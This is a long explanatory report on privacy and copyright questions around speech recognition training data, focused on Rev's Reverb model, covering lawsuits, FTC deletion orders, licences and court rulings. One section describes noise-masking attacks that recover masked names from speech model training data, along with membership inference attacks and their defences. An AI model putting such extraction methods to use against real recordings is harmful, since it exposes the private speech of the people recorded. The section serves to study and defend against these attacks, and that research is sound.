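Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued Otter in August 2025, claiming that it secretly recorded private conversations and used them to train its transcription service (Michigan Public, 2025). He had no Otter account but had joined a Zoom meeting in which Otter's note-taking tool was running, according to Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*. The court later combined his case with others as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*.

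ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) explains the plaintiffs' objections to Otter's privacy policy. The policy told customers to get permission from co-workers, friends and others on the call, but the plaintiffs argue that few participants would ever see this instruction. They also object that Otter kept recordings for as long as its purposes required, because one of those purposes was training, which has no natural end. Rev also leaves it to customers to obtain consent and describes its use of data as perpetual.

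In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai proceed. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) lists claims under California's Invasion of Privacy Act, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) and the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which includes the Wiretap Act. Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. According to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026), some plaintiffs had not shown that they could reasonably expect privacy.

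Training was central to the ruling. Otter argued that its service was only a tool for the meeting's host. As Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains, the judge found it plausible that Otter had also used the conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine learning models. If so, Otter could count as a third-party eavesdropper under California law. The ruling only allowed the case to proceed, and Otter may still win.

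The reasoning would not apply directly to Reverb. Wiretap laws mainly concern intercepting a conversation while it is happening, and Otter's tool captures speech live. The journalist in the example made his own recording and sent it to Rev afterwards, so a claim by the nurse would more likely rest on general privacy or consumer law. However, Rev now lists a supplier that records meetings, so part of its current business looks more like Otter's.

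Courts have not settled on a rule for such cases. Holland & Knight (2026) report decisions for both sides, including one from November 2025 that let callers proceed with a suit against Invoca, a company whose software records calls for other businesses. In a suit against SoundHound, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached an AI voice agent argues that hearing the call "will be recorded" did not tell her that another company would keep it to improve its models, according to Bleicher and Landis. Another case is against Granola, a note-taking company that lets customers on some plans opt out of training, but not the other people in their meetings. Google won a dismissal in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that its Gemini assistant accessed, but they have since amended their complaint.

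People whose voices are in a private corpus face the same problem of proof. In Chicago, journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators have sued nine technology companies for allegedly training on their voices without consent. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) reports that the suits rely partly on BIPA, which allows $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Apple's lawyers replied that the plaintiffs had shown only that their recordings were on the internet, not that Apple had used them. That is a reasonable defence, but only the companies know what is in their corpora. The nurse would have even less evidence, because her interview was never public.

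### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can make a company delete models it trained on misused data, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC first used it in 2019, according to the legal article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. The article argues that the remedy is often inappropriate, partly because regulators and litigants have extended it to models whose harm comes from how people use them.

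In a 2021 settlement, the FTC ordered Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users (quoted in Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021). Under wording like that, one unlawful recording among thousands could be enough to require a model's deletion. In 2023, Amazon's doorbell company Ring agreed to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, according to Fortune's *Amazon's Ring and Alexa privacy charges include lessons* (2023).

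The FTC's case over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is closer to speech recognition. The FTC said Amazon had kept children's recordings for years, ignored parents' requests to delete them and used data it had unlawfully kept to improve Alexa. Amazon had to pay $25 million, delete certain recordings and stop using them for training. *United States v. Amazon.com, Inc., Stipulated Order* (2023) restricts "data products", which it defines broadly enough to include any model developed with users' voice information. But the announcement does not mention deleting existing Alexa models, so this order was milder than Everalbum's.

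The FTC also found that Amazon sometimes deleted the audio but kept transcripts elsewhere, in a form it could use for product development. A complete deletion from Rev's corpus would have to remove the recording, the transcript and any training clips cut from them.

Such orders may become rarer. In March 2026, the FTC settled with OkCupid without ordering any deletion, although the dating site had given users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that, on the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people viewed deletion as one of the "more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out.

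Clarifai deleted the data anyway, and The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that it also removed the facial recognition models it had trained on the photos. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) adds that Clarifai told a member of Congress it had not shared the data with third parties. A company that keeps its models on its own servers can delete them completely, or nearly so.

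Rev could not do this with Reverb. It could erase its own copies and take down its Hugging Face page, but other people have had the weights since October 2024. Some have reposted them, and others may have fine-tuned them or stored them offline. An order against Rev would not normally bind a stranger who downloaded the model in good faith. Rev has contact details for people who used its own download page and could ask them to delete their copies, but it has no such details for people who got the model elsewhere. Its licence lets it demand deletion from users who break the terms, but a nurse's objection does not put a user in breach.

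Rev also cannot remove one interview from a published model by sending out a small correction. All the recordings shaped the same weights, so no separate part of the file holds the nurse's interview. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without it. Rev could then switch every customer of a hosted service to the new version at once, but it could only offer that version to people who had downloaded the weights, and they might keep using the old one.

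Consent before publication matters much more for an open model than for a private one. Someone who lets a transcription company train on her recordings can reasonably expect some way to change her mind later. She loses most of that ability once the weights are published, so a company that plans to release them should say so when it asks for consent.

### A usable provenance record

Rev would need to know which models learned from a recording before it could respond properly to an objection. In advice to companies that use AI transcription, Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* recommends logging consent, vendor access and training in a form that is ready for an audit. A record for the nurse's interview could look like this, with invented details:

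| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Uploaded by a Rev.com customer in March 2021 |
| Terms | The version in force that month, and any later notice to the customer |
| Speaker's consent | To recording: yes. To training or publication of weights: not asked |
| Evidence of consent | The customer's promise only |
| Sensitive content | Health information; the speaker names her employer |
| Transcription | Verbatim, by two freelancers and a reviewer, with the version of their contract |
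| Processing | Account details removed, spoken names kept, four minutes discarded |
| Objections | Customer opted out in May 2025 |
| Models | Reverb, weights published in October 2024 |

The record has to list each kind of consent separately, because someone may agree to a transcript but refuse every other use. It also has to link each recording to every model trained on it. Otherwise, Rev could delete the nurse's file and still not know which models to retrain.

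Rev should not publish these entries, since they could identify the people it is trying to protect. It could instead publish how many hours came from customers, partners or public sources, which version of the terms covered them, and how many hours had a speaker's consent to training. Some disclosure laws already require summaries of training data, though usually in less detail.

For old recordings, Rev may be able to fill in little more than the upload date and the terms, because it never dealt with the speakers, but it could enter "unknown" for the rest. A university deciding whether to build on Reverb would then at least know how many of the 200,000 hours depended only on a customer's promise.

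## Can private speech be recovered from released weights?

Suppose the journalist sent Rev his full interview with the nurse, then broadcast it with her name bleeped out. If the recording is in Reverb's corpus, a listener could play the bleeped version to the model and see what it writes in the gap. Google researchers tried something very similar on another speech recognition model, which sometimes wrote the right name. Nobody appears to have published such a test on Reverb, so any estimate of the risk has to rely on experiments with other models.

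### Why a transcription model can memorize

A speech recognition model learns which sounds match which words and which words tend to follow others. It needs both because speech is often unclear. For example, "the sky" can sound just like "this guy". The model usually learns general patterns of English from many examples, but if only one recording in the corpus contains a certain phrase, the model may memorize that phrase.

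These word habits are easiest to see when there is no speech to transcribe. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 40.3% of 301,317 clips without speech. Common outputs included "thanks for watching" and subtitle credits, one of which named a transcriber. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that Whisper's decoder is in effect a language model, which relies on its learned word patterns when the audio provides little information. A model can therefore output training text when nobody has spoken it. But "thanks for watching" must have occurred very often in Whisper's training data, so these results don't show that a model would output text that might occur only once, such as a nurse's name.

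### Filling in a missing name

Amid, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) introduced the attack, which they call noise masking, in *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*. They trained a model on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of audiobooks, and took roughly 9,600 training sentences in which a name follows "mister". They replaced the name with silence or background noise and ran the model on the altered audio. With silence, the model transcribed the correct name 11.8% of the time and some name from the training data 55.2% of the time. It got only 0.9% right on sentences it had not trained on, so lucky guesses probably explain few of the successes.

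The attack worked best with the original speaker's voice. When a synthetic voice read the same training sentences, accuracy with silence in place of the name fell to 1.6%. Accuracy also roughly halved when the silence had a fixed length instead of matching the length of the missing name. A broadcast that bleeps out the nurse's name would still give an attacker her voice and, usually, the length of the name.

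Audiobooks probably make the attack easier, because a novel repeats its characters' names in many sentences. The model's answers are also unreliable. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) tested a model that had first learned from audio without transcripts. They then trained it to transcribe other recordings, after removing sentences with names that followed titles such as "mister". The model still produced the exact name for about 1.5% of the masked sentences from the first stage. When the researchers discarded doubtful answers, at most about 8% of the remaining names were correct. Someone who got a name for the nurse this way would need other evidence before believing it.

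### Planted recordings

Names are convenient to test because the model has to supply something missing from the audio. A model that correctly transcribes a complete training recording may just be good at transcription. Similarly, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a language model's reproduction of training text is not evidence of memorization unless the model does worse on comparable text that was not in its training data.

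Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, tested for memorization using recordings that a model could hardly transcribe unless it had memorized them. In each clip, a synthetic voice read seven random words at four times normal speed. They added between one and 16 copies of each clip to LibriSpeech, then fine-tuned models with 300 million and 600 million parameters on the combined data. Models that had not been trained on such clips got almost every character wrong, but the fine-tuned models could transcribe the added clips accurately.

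To measure this, the researchers ranked each planted clip by its error rate among 20,000 similar clips that they had kept out of training. They then calculated its "exposure":

exposure = log₂(number of unseen clips) − log₂(rank of the planted clip)

Each extra point of exposure means the rank has halved, and the maximum here is about 14.3. Clips planted 16 times almost always reached the maximum in the larger model. In a follow-up, *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (Wang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), clips planted only once had an average exposure of 4.8, which corresponds to a rank in the top 4%.

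A clip planted once in the training data is still used many times, because training goes through the same data repeatedly. The follow-up used 128 processors, each handling four clips per step, for 20,000 steps, or more than 10 million clips. LibriSpeech has about 280,000, so the model trained on even a single planted copy around 36 times. Rev has not said how many times Reverb's speech recognition model went through its corpus.

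These experiments show that weights can retain a recording, but the researchers had to play the whole clip to find out, which someone without the recording could not have done. In 2023, Wang and colleagues knew of no work that had reconstructed the audio used to train a speech recognition model. Reverb produces only text, so nobody can simply get it to play back the nurse's voice.

### Detecting whether someone is in the corpus

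A membership inference attack tries to establish whether a model was trained on a particular recording or a particular person's speech, without recovering what was said. This can be harmful in itself. For example, if everyone in the corpus was a patient at the same clinic, a successful attack would reveal that the speaker was a patient there. It could also help a podcaster who suspects that a company trained a model on her episodes.

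In *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, Shah, Szurley and colleagues (2021) predicted membership in the training data with precision and recall above 60%, using only the models' transcripts. Stronger measures against overfitting reduced the attack's overall accuracy to 52%, barely better than chance. Even then, its precision exceeded 75% for a quarter of the speakers, so low average accuracy can hide people who are much easier to detect.

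Some attacks only appear to detect which recordings a model was trained on. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, tested two open models that take in audio and produce text. On LibriSpeech, their attack on one model scored 93.8, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But a simple classifier that never used the model scored 99.8, because the training and test recordings sounded different. On SPGISpeech, a collection of earnings calls whose training and test recordings were well matched, the attacks scored 51.9 and 50.7.

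Dong and colleagues also replaced the voices with a synthetic one, and the remaining signal disappeared. They conclude that the models memorize the link between a voice and its words. This is plausible, but the clearest drop for speech was on VoxPopuli, where the classifier had scored 66.7 without using the model, so the synthetic voice may simply have removed differences in recording conditions.

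The best evidence that training on a person's voice leaves a detectable trace in a model comes from *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned a model on 100 speakers and trained a classifier on the values inside the model's sixth layer. For five of the speakers, the classifier detected membership in the training data with 75% accuracy, using sentences the model had not been trained on. On a model trained without those five people, accuracy was 52%. However, each speaker made up about 1% of this small dataset, whereas an hour-long interview would be 0.0005% of Reverb's corpus.

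### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence is to remove sensitive words before training. This stopped Amid and colleagues' attack from recovering any correct names, but a developer has to know what to remove, and a filter for names will miss a diagnosis or an address. The researchers also tried deleting a random word from each training clip and adding background noise to some clips. Together, these measures worked well against attacks that used silence but much less well against those that used other noises. Adding background noise alone made the model leak more.

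Removing duplicates is of limited use for speech. Jagielski and colleagues deleted recordings with often-repeated phrases, but a person's name may not be repeated often enough for recordings containing it to be deleted.

Another approach, called clipping, limits each example's influence by capping the size of its gradient, the adjustment it makes to the weights during training. Without a cap, an unusual recording can produce a very large gradient. Capping every example's gradient separately slows training considerably, so Wang and colleagues also capped the average gradient on each processor, which adds almost no time.

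Differential privacy combines the cap with random noise, and is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. For any two datasets that differ by one example, the probability of any training outcome may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a very small allowance, δ. A lower ε gives stronger protection. *Differentially Private Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning for Large ASR Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used an ε of 10. Some researchers consider this reasonable, although it allows a factor of about 22,000. Even at this setting, the error rate more than doubled.

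The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech, using the harder test set where a study reports two.

| Defence | Effect | WER without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names (Amid and colleagues) | Correct names fall from 11.8% to 0% | 4.5, 4.6 |
| Deleting random words and adding noise (Amid and colleagues) | From 11.8% to 0.3% with silence; from 7.9% to 5.9% with other noises | 4.5, 4.6 |
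| Removing repeated phrases (Jagielski and colleagues) | From 1.6% to between 0.6% and 2.3% | 4.0, 3.8 to 4.0 |
| Clipping each example, 600 million parameters (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | Little sign of memorization with up to 16 copies; training takes about twice as long | 4.00, 4.09 |
| Clipping on each processor, 600 million parameters (Wang and colleagues, 2024) | No sign of memorization with up to four copies | 3.99, 3.80 |
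| Differential privacy, ε = 10 (Liu and colleagues) | A formal limit for each example | 3.4, 8.1 |

Clipping on each processor looks like the best trade-off, since it slightly improved accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a stronger attack. Differential privacy would probably reduce accuracy less on a corpus as large as Rev's, where each clip has less influence on the model. Protecting individual clips may still not protect the nurse, because Rev would have cut her interview into many clips. *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023) therefore recommends protecting all of a person's data together, and reports that this is workable for speech recognition.

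Developers can also try to remove a speaker's influence from a model after training. Ok and colleagues reduced an attack's accuracy on five speakers from 60.1% to 52.6%, about the level for a model that had never trained on them. Transcription did not get worse for new speakers. Like retraining, this would not change copies of Reverb that people have already downloaded.

### What this means for Reverb

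Reverb is about the size of the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments by either of Rev's two parameter counts, and it has the same type of encoder. So it could almost certainly memorize some of its training data. Bhandari and colleagues do not mention clipping, differential privacy, removing names or any test for memorization.

Reverb cannot contain its whole corpus. At a typical quality for speech recognition, 200,000 hours of audio would take up about 23 terabytes, while the weights take up one or two gigabytes. Even the transcripts would probably be several times larger than the weights. Any memorization must therefore be patchy, as it is in language models. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences by some estimates, and duplication makes memorization more likely.

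The size of the corpus should also protect people who appear in it once. *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models built to study memorization, showed that a model memorizes a given sensitive passage less well when the training corpus is larger. Reverb's corpus is about 200 times the size of LibriSpeech. If the nurse gave one interview, her name is probably hard to recover. The risk is higher for someone whose name recurs, such as a defendant in a case for which a law firm uploaded dozens of recordings.

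Rev trained the smaller diarization model on its fine-tuning data 17 times over, but the model is tiny and does not produce words, so it could at most reveal something about voices. The original pyannote model is also public, so anyone can calculate how Rev's training changed the weights. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) inferred speakers' accents from such changes, but they studied federated learning, where the updates come from separate participants. Rev's changes combine 26,000 hours of many people's speech, so they would be much harder to trace to one person.

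None of this gives a leakage rate for Reverb. Rev could measure one by masking names in recordings from the corpus and in similar recordings it had left out. Outsiders do not know which recordings Rev used. However, a podcaster who had sent her episodes to Rev could compare them with episodes she made after October 2024, which cannot be in the corpus. She would need to use the same microphone and cover similar subjects in both sets, because otherwise any difference might only reflect a change in her show.

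### Weights compared with a paid service

Keeping a model behind a paid service does not prevent these attacks, because noise masking only requires submitting audio and reading the transcript. At Rev's price of 20 cents an hour, submitting all 9,600 of Amid and colleagues' training sentences, once with each of six kinds of noise, would cost about $40. But the provider could notice thousands of nearly identical recordings with gaps in them and block the account.

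| What an attacker can do | Paid service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Submit altered recordings | Yes, but the provider can monitor and limit this | Yes, without limit |
| See how probable the model finds each word | Only if the provider shows this | Yes |
| Examine the internal layers | No | Yes |
| Train the model further | Only if the provider offers it | Yes |
| Try attacks invented later | Only while the provider keeps the model running | Yes, indefinitely |

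Access to the internal layers could matter a good deal. In Ok and colleagues' experiment, the trace of the five speakers was clear in the model's middle layers but faded in the last ones, so someone who saw only transcripts would probably have learned less. Reverb's users can also have the decoder write the transcript instead of only helping to choose the wording. That may make the decoder more likely to fill a gap with words from its training data, though nobody seems to have tested this.

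The likelihood of extraction also matters under European privacy law. In an opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case, based partly on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. Rev would find it harder to show that extraction is unlikely from weights anyone can examine than from a service it controls.

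## Do limits on training data carry over to the model?

If a model's weights can retain parts of its training recordings, a licence on those recordings might also limit what people may do with the model. This matters to a start-up that wants to know who could lift the non-commercial restriction on a speech model. Some developers choose the restriction so that they can sell commercial licences. Others have trained on data under a non-commercial licence and believe they must pass the restriction on.

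### Whose limit is it?

Rev appears to have chosen Reverb's non-commercial label itself. It also offers commercial licences for the same models, which it could not safely do if it had the training recordings for non-commercial use only.

Suppose instead that a university laboratory trains a speech recognition model on 2,000 hours of lectures that the lecturers published under a Creative Commons NonCommercial (NC) licence. The laboratory labels its model non-commercial because it thinks the lecturers' licence requires this. If the start-up offered $10,000 for a commercial licence, the laboratory would have to refuse, because it believes only the lecturers can permit commercial use. The start-up would need to ask every lecturer for permission, or pay the laboratory to train a new model without the lectures.

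By offering a paid licence, Rev acts as though it has the right to allow commercial use, but this does not prove that its corpus is free of such limits. If Rev had mixed in a public dataset with an NC licence, or if some customers had agreed only to in-house training, a paying business could face the same objections as a free user. The free licence disclaims any promise that Rev holds the necessary rights, so a business negotiating a paid one should ask for that promise in writing.

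### What the licences on public datasets leave out

Developers without a private corpus often train on public datasets, whose licences can be misleading. Longpre, Singh and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that traces where AI training data comes from, audited 3,916 of these datasets in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024). The datasets were released between 1990 and 2024: 3,717 for text, 95 for speech and 104 for video.

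Tracing a dataset's terms is slow because people often repackage a dataset several times and lose the original terms. AI researchers who knew the field traced each dataset by hand through code repositories, websites and papers to its original sources. They recorded whether the dataset's own licence allowed commercial use, forbade it or was unclear. They also recorded the terms of each source, such as a website's terms of service, and classified the dataset by the strictest terms they found. A dataset with nine unrestricted sources and one restricted source therefore counted as restricted.

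Only 25% of the text datasets, 33% of the speech datasets and 32% of the video datasets had non-commercial licences. But datasets with at least one restricted source held 99.8% of the text, 78.6% of the speech and 99.1% of the video, measured in tokens or hours. Text was often restricted because a model from OpenAI or another company had generated some of it, and the company's terms forbid using that output to build a competitor. For speech and video, the restrictions usually came from websites and social media.

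The speech figures look very different depending on whether one counts datasets or hours.

| Speech data | Share of the 95 datasets | Share of about 775,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Licence forbids commercial use | 32.6% | 26.2% |
| Licence missing or unclear | 13.7% | 0.9% |
| Licence allows commercial use | 53.7% | 73.0% |
| At least one source is restricted | 23.2% | 78.6% |
| Licence allows commercial use, but a source is restricted | 7.4% | 54.2% |
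| Licence allows commercial use, and no source is restricted or unclear | 27.4% | 5.4% |

Just seven datasets account for the 54.2% of hours where the dataset has a permissive licence but its source is restricted. YouTube, which supplied 69% of the speech data, is the main reason for this mismatch. Its terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site (collect material automatically), even if the uploader chose a permissive licence for the video. A start-up that checked only the dataset licences would conclude that it could use almost three quarters of the hours commercially.

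Longpre and colleagues summarise the source limits as "non-commercial restrictions", but their category also includes sources that forbid crawling, AI development or any use at all. A charity that crawls YouTube breaks the site's terms just as a company does, so much of the 78.6% concerns how people collect the audio, not whether they earn money from it. The researchers also leave open whether such terms are enforceable. Their figures are good evidence that dataset licences omit many source restrictions, but they do not show that most public speech data is closed only to businesses.

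The audit also helps explain why Rev's corpus is worth paying for. About 42,000 of the audited hours have a permissive licence and no doubtful source, and they are spread over many languages. Rev's corpus is nearly five times as large and entirely in English. The audit covered only public datasets, though, so it doesn't show whether Rev's recordings would pass the same test.

### When a data licence matters

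A copyright licence gives permission, so if the law lets the laboratory copy the lectures without permission, the laboratory can disregard the licence's conditions. Creative Commons accepts that its own licences apply only where someone needs permission under copyright.

The laboratory has to copy the lectures to train on them. Some countries have copyright exceptions that allow such copying, at least for some purposes, and the NC condition has no effect at this stage if an exception applies. Without one, a company that trained on the lectures for profit would infringe the lecturers' copyright, even if the finished model retained nothing from the lectures.

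The start-up is in a different position because it downloaded the model and never copied the lectures for training. The lecturers' copyright affects it only if the weights contain a copy or an adaptation of a lecture, since anyone who copied the weights would then be copying the lecture too. Even if the developer trained the model unlawfully, that does not by itself make the model unlawful to use, so the lecturers might have a strong claim against the developer and none against the people who use the model.

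A contract could still impose a limit that copyright does not. For example, the laboratory might have promised the lecturers that nobody would sell the model.

The effect also depends on which conditions the licence contains. According to Creative Commons, the non-commercial (NC) restriction applies to every use that needs permission, including private copying. The requirements to credit the creator (BY) and pass on the same licence (ShareAlike, or SA), and the ban on adaptations (NoDerivatives, or ND), apply only when someone shares the work or an adaptation publicly. A company could therefore train on ShareAlike recordings and keep the weights on its own servers without licensing them to anyone. If it published the weights, and they contained an adaptation of the recordings, it would have to use the same licence.

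### What Creative Commons recommends

Creative Commons offers guidance for developers who would rather follow the licences than work out which exceptions apply in which country. The guidance is based on the strictest reading of the law, and Creative Commons warns that following it will probably lead to "overcompliance".

| Condition on the training data | What a cautious developer should do |
|---|---|
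| Attribution (BY) | Credit the creators, for example with a link to the source of the dataset |
| ShareAlike (SA) | Put any publicly shared model or output based on the data under the same licence |
| NonCommercial (NC) | Avoid commercial gain at every stage, from copying the data to sharing the trained model |
| NoDerivatives (ND) | Leave the data out of training |

A non-commercial label on a model may therefore reflect caution rather than a legal duty. The laboratory in the example would be following this guidance, but a court might still find that the laboratory had been free to release the model on any terms.

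The cautious approach can also be impossible to follow when a model combines materials with different licences. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes Reverb on Earnings-22, the set of earnings calls that Rev's staff published, and wants to share the result. Rev's model licence requires her to keep its ban on commercial use. Under the cautious guidance, she would also have to release her model under the dataset's ShareAlike licence, which permits commercial use, so she couldn't comply with both. Rev could waive its own terms, but not any rights held by the companies whose calls are in the set.

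Szkalej and Senftleben, copyright scholars at the University of Amsterdam, explain in a report for the Open Future Foundation that many projects rely on ShareAlike clauses to stop others from taking freely shared work and closing it off. The article *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences* identifies obstacles to applying these clauses to AI. Anyone enforcing one would have to trace which uses during training were relevant to copyright, show that no exception applied, and find protected traces of the work. Finding such traces is especially hard with a speech recognition model, which produces text only when it receives audio.

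By contrast, Creative Commons (2025) told creators in a post introducing its guidance that copyright often permits AI training, so its licence conditions have "limited application to machine reuse". It reviewed this position in September 2026 and kept it. *CC License Guidance* still recommends the most flexible licence that suits the creator's aims, because a stricter one may limit what people do with a work without preventing AI companies from using it. A lecturer who wants to be certain nobody trains on her lectures would have to keep them offline.

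These positions are compatible, because a developer may sensibly follow conditions that the law might not impose, but a creator should not count on every developer doing so. The lecturers might have chosen NC specifically to keep their voices out of commercial products, and it may not achieve that. Creative Commons' *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* acknowledges that licensing alone cannot deal with all such concerns. The organization is developing a separate system, CC Signals, for people to state how they want AI developers to use their work.

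### Song lyrics in a language model

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London disagreed on whether a model's weights can be a copy of its training data. In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos". OpenAI had used the lyrics to train its language models GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, with web search turned off. It answered with recognizable versions of the lyrics. OpenAI replied that users could provoke almost any output, and demonstrated this with a 13-part riddle that led the chatbot to combine lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle supported GEMA's case because it contained a clue to every word, whereas GEMA's lawyers had given little more than the title.

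The regional court, Landgericht (LG) München I, found for GEMA on this point on 11 November. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats the memorized lyrics as copies inside the model. European law defines copying broadly, in any form and by any means. An MP3 file is a copy of a song although it discards part of the sound, and some image files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. The judges therefore did not require GEMA to identify a particular set of numbers that held "Atemlos". It also did not matter to them whether the process was called storage or, as OpenAI described it, learning patterns, so long as the model could reproduce the text.

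OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital works to find patterns, trends and correlations. According to the court, the exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble a corpus, but not copies that remain in the model after training, because these do more than prepare for the analysis. Rights holders can also opt out of the exception, and GEMA had published an opt-out on its website.

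On this reasoning, an NC licence could have no effect while a company assembles its corpus but matter once the model has memorized a work. The start-up would need permission to copy that work along with the weights, and the licence allows only non-commercial use. The limit would apply only to memorized works. If the laboratory's model had memorized one lecture out of 2,000, only that lecture's rights holder could object on this ground. But the laboratory could not simply delete the lecture from the weights, so one valid claim might be enough to stop a company from selling the model.

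LG München I also accepted that a copy can exist even if someone needs special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters, to perceive it. This matters for published weights because a developer could not rely on ordinary users being unable to extract the text.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), which expects that the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. An online case tracker's entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini assistant's responses infringe copyright. That opinion concerns a system's output, which is easier to compare with an original than a file of weights is.

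### Photographs in an image model

A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London rejected the main remaining copyright claim in Getty Images' case against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty, which licenses photographs, had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI trained the model in the United Kingdom, according to Tobitt (2025) in Press Gazette.

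Getty continued with a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in unlawful copies that somebody else may have made. Stability AI had brought the weights into Britain and distributed them, and Getty claimed that making them would have infringed its copyright if the training had taken place there (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that something intangible could be an "article" under the relevant law (one of the ruling's main points, according to Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). Downloadable weights can therefore fall under the same rules as pirated discs. But the article must also be an "infringing copy", and she held that the weights were not one. She found that they were purely the product of patterns and features learned in training and "have never contained or stored an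 infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

It also did not matter that Stability AI had copied photographs to train the model. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes the judge's conclusion that it was "not enough" for the copying to coincide with the making of the model. On the judge's view, a developer such as a laboratory could infringe copyright during training and still produce weights that others, such as a start-up, may lawfully import and share.

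The two courts differed partly because the evidence differed. GEMA showed that the model output the lyrics, while Getty's argument did not depend on finding any photograph in the weights. An English claimant who extracted a recognizable photograph with a simple prompt would have a better case than Getty had. The judges also described learning differently. Smith contrasted learned patterns with stored copies, whereas the Munich court thought that learned patterns could be a copy if the model reproduced the work.

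Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. According to Tobitt, she said the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". She refused Stability AI permission to appeal on a trademark point it had lost, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. If Getty wins, importing weights could be unlawful because of how the developer made them, even if they contain no copy of a photograph. Limits on training data would then carry over much further in England than under the Munich ruling.

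### From lyrics to audio

The Munich court applied its approach to sound in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported that Suno would have to pay damages. According to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter, the court found that Suno had infringed copyright by training on six songs in the United States, holding memorized copies in Germany, offering the model to the public and generating the outputs. The newsletter notes that the ruling directly contradicts the Getty ruling on whether a model copies what it memorizes.

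This reasoning would be much harder to apply to Reverb than to Suno's model. A user can ask Suno's model for a song by name, but Reverb transcribes a recording that the user supplies, so an accurate transcript is not evidence of memorization. Noise masking recovered missing names from other speech models, but copyright does not protect a name on its own. A claimant would have to get Reverb to produce a longer, original passage that was missing from the audio.

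The claimant would also have to prove that Rev had trained on the recording, whereas OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. Copyright in the recordings is therefore unlikely to limit what people can do with Reverb, even in Germany. The risk is greater for text-to-speech and music models, because they produce audio that a court can compare directly with a recording.

### The position in the United States

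American law has no general exception for text and data mining. Developers in the United States usually rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Whether it applies depends partly on whether the new use is "transformative" (serves a different purpose from the original) and whether it harms the market for the original.

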